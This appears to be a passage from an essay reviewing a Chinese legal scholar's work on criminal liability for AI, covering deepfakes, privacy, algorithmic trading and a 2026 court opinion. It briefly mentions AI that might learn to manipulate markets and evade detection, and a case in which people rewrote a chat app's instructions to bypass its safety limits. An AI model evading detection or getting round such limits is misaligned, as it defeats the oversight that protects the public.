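Liu starts by rejecting four reasons for denying that ChatGPT can be criminally responsible. He argues that not being human doesn't by itself stop the law from holding it guilty. He also argues that it may have the capacity for criminal responsibility without being alive, and a consciousness and will of its own without a human brain. None of the criminal code's punishments suit it, but he doesn't think this settles whether it can be a defendant.

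Three of these points repeat arguments from his 2018 and 2019 work. His critics' objections to comparing machines with companies and to punishing machines still apply.

The point about brains matters most. Ye Liangfang had argued that consciousness can't arise in a machine by itself or be put there from outside. Liu is right that the lack of a brain doesn't prove this, but that gives no reason to believe a machine can become conscious.

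Liu's positive argument borrows its language from the philosopher Immanuel Kant. Everything in nature obeys natural laws, which act on it from outside. Human beings are also subject to moral laws, which they give themselves and are free to follow or break. Liu suggests that generative AI may, like humans, be a "species" under both kinds of law. He then presumes that it may have free will, which would meet the most essential condition for criminal responsibility.

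This argument is close to circular. For Kant, we know that we are free because we recognise that we ought to do something even when we don't want to. Someone would first have to show that ChatGPT recognises an "ought", and Liu only says that it may. A chatbot that refuses a harmful request is doing what its developers trained it to do, which looks more like following a rule from outside. Training doesn't settle the matter, since parents train children too, but courts have long experience of children growing into responsible adults and no such experience with machines on which to base a presumption.

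The argument also fits badly with his own categories. He defines weak AI as having no will, so if ChatGPT may have free will, it may not be weak AI. The most charitable reading is that he is describing what generative AI could become, as the word "emergence" in his title suggests. In that case, his position has changed less than it seems. He still thinks only a machine with a will can be guilty, but his candidate is now generative AI, a kind of product people use every day.

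### Privacy and automated trading

Much of his other recent work is about people who misuse AI. In the 2025 article on privacy, he argues that generative AI is weakening people's control over their information, as they stop making informed decisions and accept the default. A large model can also combine many harmless details into information that identifies someone, which Liu calls "derivative" private data.

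The Criminal Law has no separate offence of seriously invading privacy and protects privacy only through other offences. Liu wants to add such an offence and to have the law say when platforms and AI providers are guilty of negligent management. His point about derivative data is a good reason for a new offence, since a person's secrets can be inferred from other data without anyone stealing them. But the possibility of such inference also makes the offence hard to draft, because journalists and researchers routinely work things out from scattered facts.

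In the 2026 article on trading, he proposes a smaller change. Article 182 already names traders who manipulate the market by abusing their funds, holdings or information. Liu would add those who abuse a technological advantage, and would rely on the catch-all clause until the article is amended. Under either provision, he would require that the trading seriously violate the market's principles of openness, fairness and impartiality, and that the trader abuse a dominant position to control the market.

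"Quote stuffing", where a trader floods an exchange with orders to clog its systems, could meet both conditions. Small orders that test the market's reaction would not. A sell-off in which similar programs at many funds sell at once would not either, because each fund decided separately.

Intent is harder to prove when a program makes the trades. Liu proposes that investigators first look for trading that departs sharply from normal patterns, then examine the algorithm behind it, checking whether it contains a module for disrupting the market, whether its settings go beyond what reasonable hedging requires, and whether people can intervene in it. If the trading matches the algorithm's design, a court could infer that the people behind it intended the manipulation.

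That should work for a program someone built to mislead other traders. It works less well for a danger Liu raises in the same paper, that generative AI may keep improving itself and invent ways to avoid detection. A system that learned to manipulate prices by itself might contain no suspicious module. Article 182 requires intent, so the system's developers could escape punishment under it even if they had been careless.

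### Deepfakes

The portal Sina reposted *人工智能时代深度伪造行为的刑法规制* (roughly, "How criminal law should regulate deepfakes in the age of AI") on 30 July 2026 and the article on AI and property crime on 27 August, crediting both to the news site Shanghai Observer (上观新闻). The journals that first published them are unconfirmed, so he may have written them well before that summer. The latest dated example in the deepfake article is from 2024.

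Liu thinks deepfakes are worse than older forgeries because people trust what they see and because almost anyone can now make one. To illustrate the loss of trust, he imagines a video of an official taking a bribe. If viewers could once be 90% sure that such a video was real and can now be only 50% sure, they will be wrong five times as often. The figures are invented, but his point that deepfakes also make people doubt genuine videos is reasonable.

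One of his real examples is less reliable. He writes that a finance manager saved a Hong Kong company from losing HK$200 million to a faked video call by noticing the folds in a curtain. The case appears to be the 2024 fraud on the engineering firm Arup, whose employee did send the money.

Liu argues that a person who makes and spreads a sexual deepfake can be guilty of defamation, but not of forcible indecency. His reading stays close to the wording of the law, because forcible indecency requires violence, coercion or a similar method. But victims of defamation normally have to bring the case themselves, and the offence covers false statements of fact, so a clip openly labelled as AI-made may fall outside it, however humiliating.

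Liu would not punish people who spread deepfakes with only indirect intent, meaning they know harm may follow and let it happen without wanting it. He says criminal law should tolerate new technology and leave room for lawful expression. The exception is large because the criminal code ordinarily treats indirect intent as intent. It could protect many of the people who make a fake spread, such as someone who suspects a clip is false and forwards it anyway.

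Liu sees the main gaps in the offence of infringing personal information. He wants a revised judicial interpretation to bring biometric data, such as faces and voiceprints, clearly within it. He also wants lawmakers to add "illegal use" to the acts it now covers, which are obtaining, selling and providing information. In the South Korean case he describes, offenders took ordinary women's photos from public social media and put the women's faces into pornography. The worst harm came from how they used the photos, so adding "illegal use" is his strongest proposal. It is also stricter than his 2022 position on general data, whose illegal use he did not want to punish. For online services, he proposes graded levels of responsibility and stronger duties to control the technology.

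Liu Yanhong and Jiang Wenzhi (2024), in *AI 换脸行为刑法规制的纠偏* (roughly, "Correcting the criminal regulation of AI face-swapping"), argue that new legislation is unnecessary. They think courts rely too much on offences that protect society, such as those on obscene material, and overlook the harm to the person whose face was used. If an offender commits several acts, they want courts to count each offence and combine the sentences instead of choosing only the most serious. That would make sentences fit the harm better, but it doesn't help where using someone's face isn't already an offence.

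### Can a machine own what it makes?

Liu's views change most clearly in the August article. In the essay he finished in 2018, weak AI was "today" and strong AI "tomorrow". He now says we are in a transition between the two. He states this as a fact in his introduction, and it does not solve the old problem of how a court would recognise strong AI.

He has also changed how he describes weak AI. He used to call it a tool, even though it could learn. In the August article he uses that description only for ordinary robots such as cash machines, which only help people to create property. He argues that generative AI can itself perform the labour that creates property, but cannot own the result because the law does not yet recognise it as a holder of rights. Once strong AI exists, he wants the law to gradually recognise it as both a holder of rights and a bearer of liability.

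The liability half of that proposal is old, but the argument from labour is new. Liu takes it from the 17th-century philosopher John Locke, who held that people come to own things by working on them, because they own themselves and therefore their labour. Generative AI does not own itself in that sense. In the same chapter of his *Second Treatise of Government*, Locke also says that the grass his horse has bitten and the turf his servant has cut belong to him. So even if a machine does the work, Locke's theory doesn't imply that the machine should own the product.

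Liu expects the growth of AI to create new targets for crime, including AI-generated works, data, virtual currency and the digital certificates known as NFTs. He says that infringing rights in them may be copyright infringement or a property crime, depending on the case. Prosecutors would first have to show that someone holds a right in the thing taken. The Supreme People's Court has deliberately left open whether AI-generated works can have copyright. The drafters of its opinion on AI disputes could not yet reach a consensus on the question, according to *技术不是"免责牌"* (2026) (roughly, "Technology is no exemption card") in the court's newspaper, *People's Court Daily* (人民法院报).

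Two recent cases also bear on his claim, which he repeats in August, that a machine can be the victim of fraud. A 2026 *Legal Daily* report, *利用人工智能实施刑事犯罪案件时有发生* (roughly, "Crimes using AI occur from time to time"), describes both. A court in Hubei convicted a man of fraud for helping fraudsters who used AI to imitate the voices of elderly people's grandsons. Three victims lost 60,000 yuan in cash. A court in Hunan convicted a student of theft after he turned still photos into moving faces that passed a payment app's face check and took more than 50,000 yuan from three people's accounts.

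By Liu's reasoning, the student also committed fraud, because he exploited an error in the app's recognition. The two results better fit Zhang Mingkai's view that deceiving a person is fraud but fooling a machine is theft. But they are only two local judgments, and the procuratorate's 2008 statement on found cards supports Liu.

### The court's opinion and other scholars

On 7 September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court published its first set of rules on AI cases, *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见* (roughly, "Opinion on handling disputes involving AI according to law"). Its 24 articles mostly cover civil matters such as faked voices, personal data and patents. It is a normative document, not a judicial interpretation, and it guides judges in applying existing law without creating new offences.

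The court tells judges to punish severely those who deliberately use AI to commit crimes, but to be cautious about innovative conduct in developing and applying AI. *为创新护航 为安全划界* (2026) (roughly, "Protecting innovation, drawing the line for safety"), from People's Daily Online (人民网), quotes the criminal clause. The clause lists uses of AI, including fraud, insult, defamation, infringing personal information and spreading obscene material, that can lead to prosecution if the conduct meets the requirements of the offence. Another clause covers drivers who fit devices that defeat a driver-assistance system's monitoring and then cause an accident.

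In its opinion, the court agrees with Liu that people can commit defamation with AI, but it doesn't adopt his proposals. Making "illegal use" of personal information a crime would require an amendment to the code. On online services, the court moved partly toward his proposal, but in civil law. If generative AI produces content that harms someone's reputation or privacy, the provider is liable if it fails to act in time after the victim notifies it. The court thanked scholars for their help with the opinion but didn't name them, and it is unconfirmed whether Liu was among them.

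The opinion also divides responsibility among developers, providers and users, and assigns none to the AI itself. Zhong Ruiyou, the chief prosecutor of Jinhua in Zhejiang province, takes a similar approach in *让人工智能在法治轨道上向善而行* (roughly, "Keeping AI on a lawful path towards good", 2026). He complains that the Criminal Law has no offences aimed specifically at AI, but thinks existing offences cover people who use AI as a tool for crime.

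Zhong treats AI that breaks its limits "autonomously" as a separate and harder problem. His example is a 2026 Shanghai case about a chat app that produced pornography for paying members. But the defendants themselves had decided to rewrite the system's instructions to get around its safety limits, so Liu's rules for weak AI would also make them responsible.

The criminal law scholars who spoke to *Legal Daily* in July 2026 saw no present need for a major revision of the Criminal Law. Wang Zhixiang of Beijing Normal University said that AI cannot form a free will and so cannot be a subject of criminal liability; Liu presumes the opposite. Chen Jingchun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law was more open to future change, but thought any major change should wait until AI agents have developed in ways that require it, whereas Liu wants lawmakers to prepare early.

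Chen Wei of Southwest University of Political Science and Law took the position closest to Liu's. He said AI is no longer simply an extension of a person's tools, but that people and companies must still bear the responsibility. He would divide that responsibility by how much each party contributed to the harm. It usually falls first on developers, because they control the algorithm and the training data. He would hold users responsible for what they could foresee from their instructions, and give them lighter sentences where the AI went further.

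Zhou Guangquan, a professor at Tsinghua University, offers a fuller account of the developers' duty in *人工智能时代的过失犯论* (roughly, "A theory of negligence in the age of AI", 2026). He argues that using AI always involves humans, so the main question is whether its designers and makers could have controlled the risk. They must gather information about possible dangers and build in reasonable safeguards, given the technology of the time. They need not have foreseen the exact accident, but a vague unease is not enough to make them guilty. This gives courts more guidance than Liu's rule that unforeseeable harm is an accident, particularly when a learning system fails in a way no one had specifically predicted.
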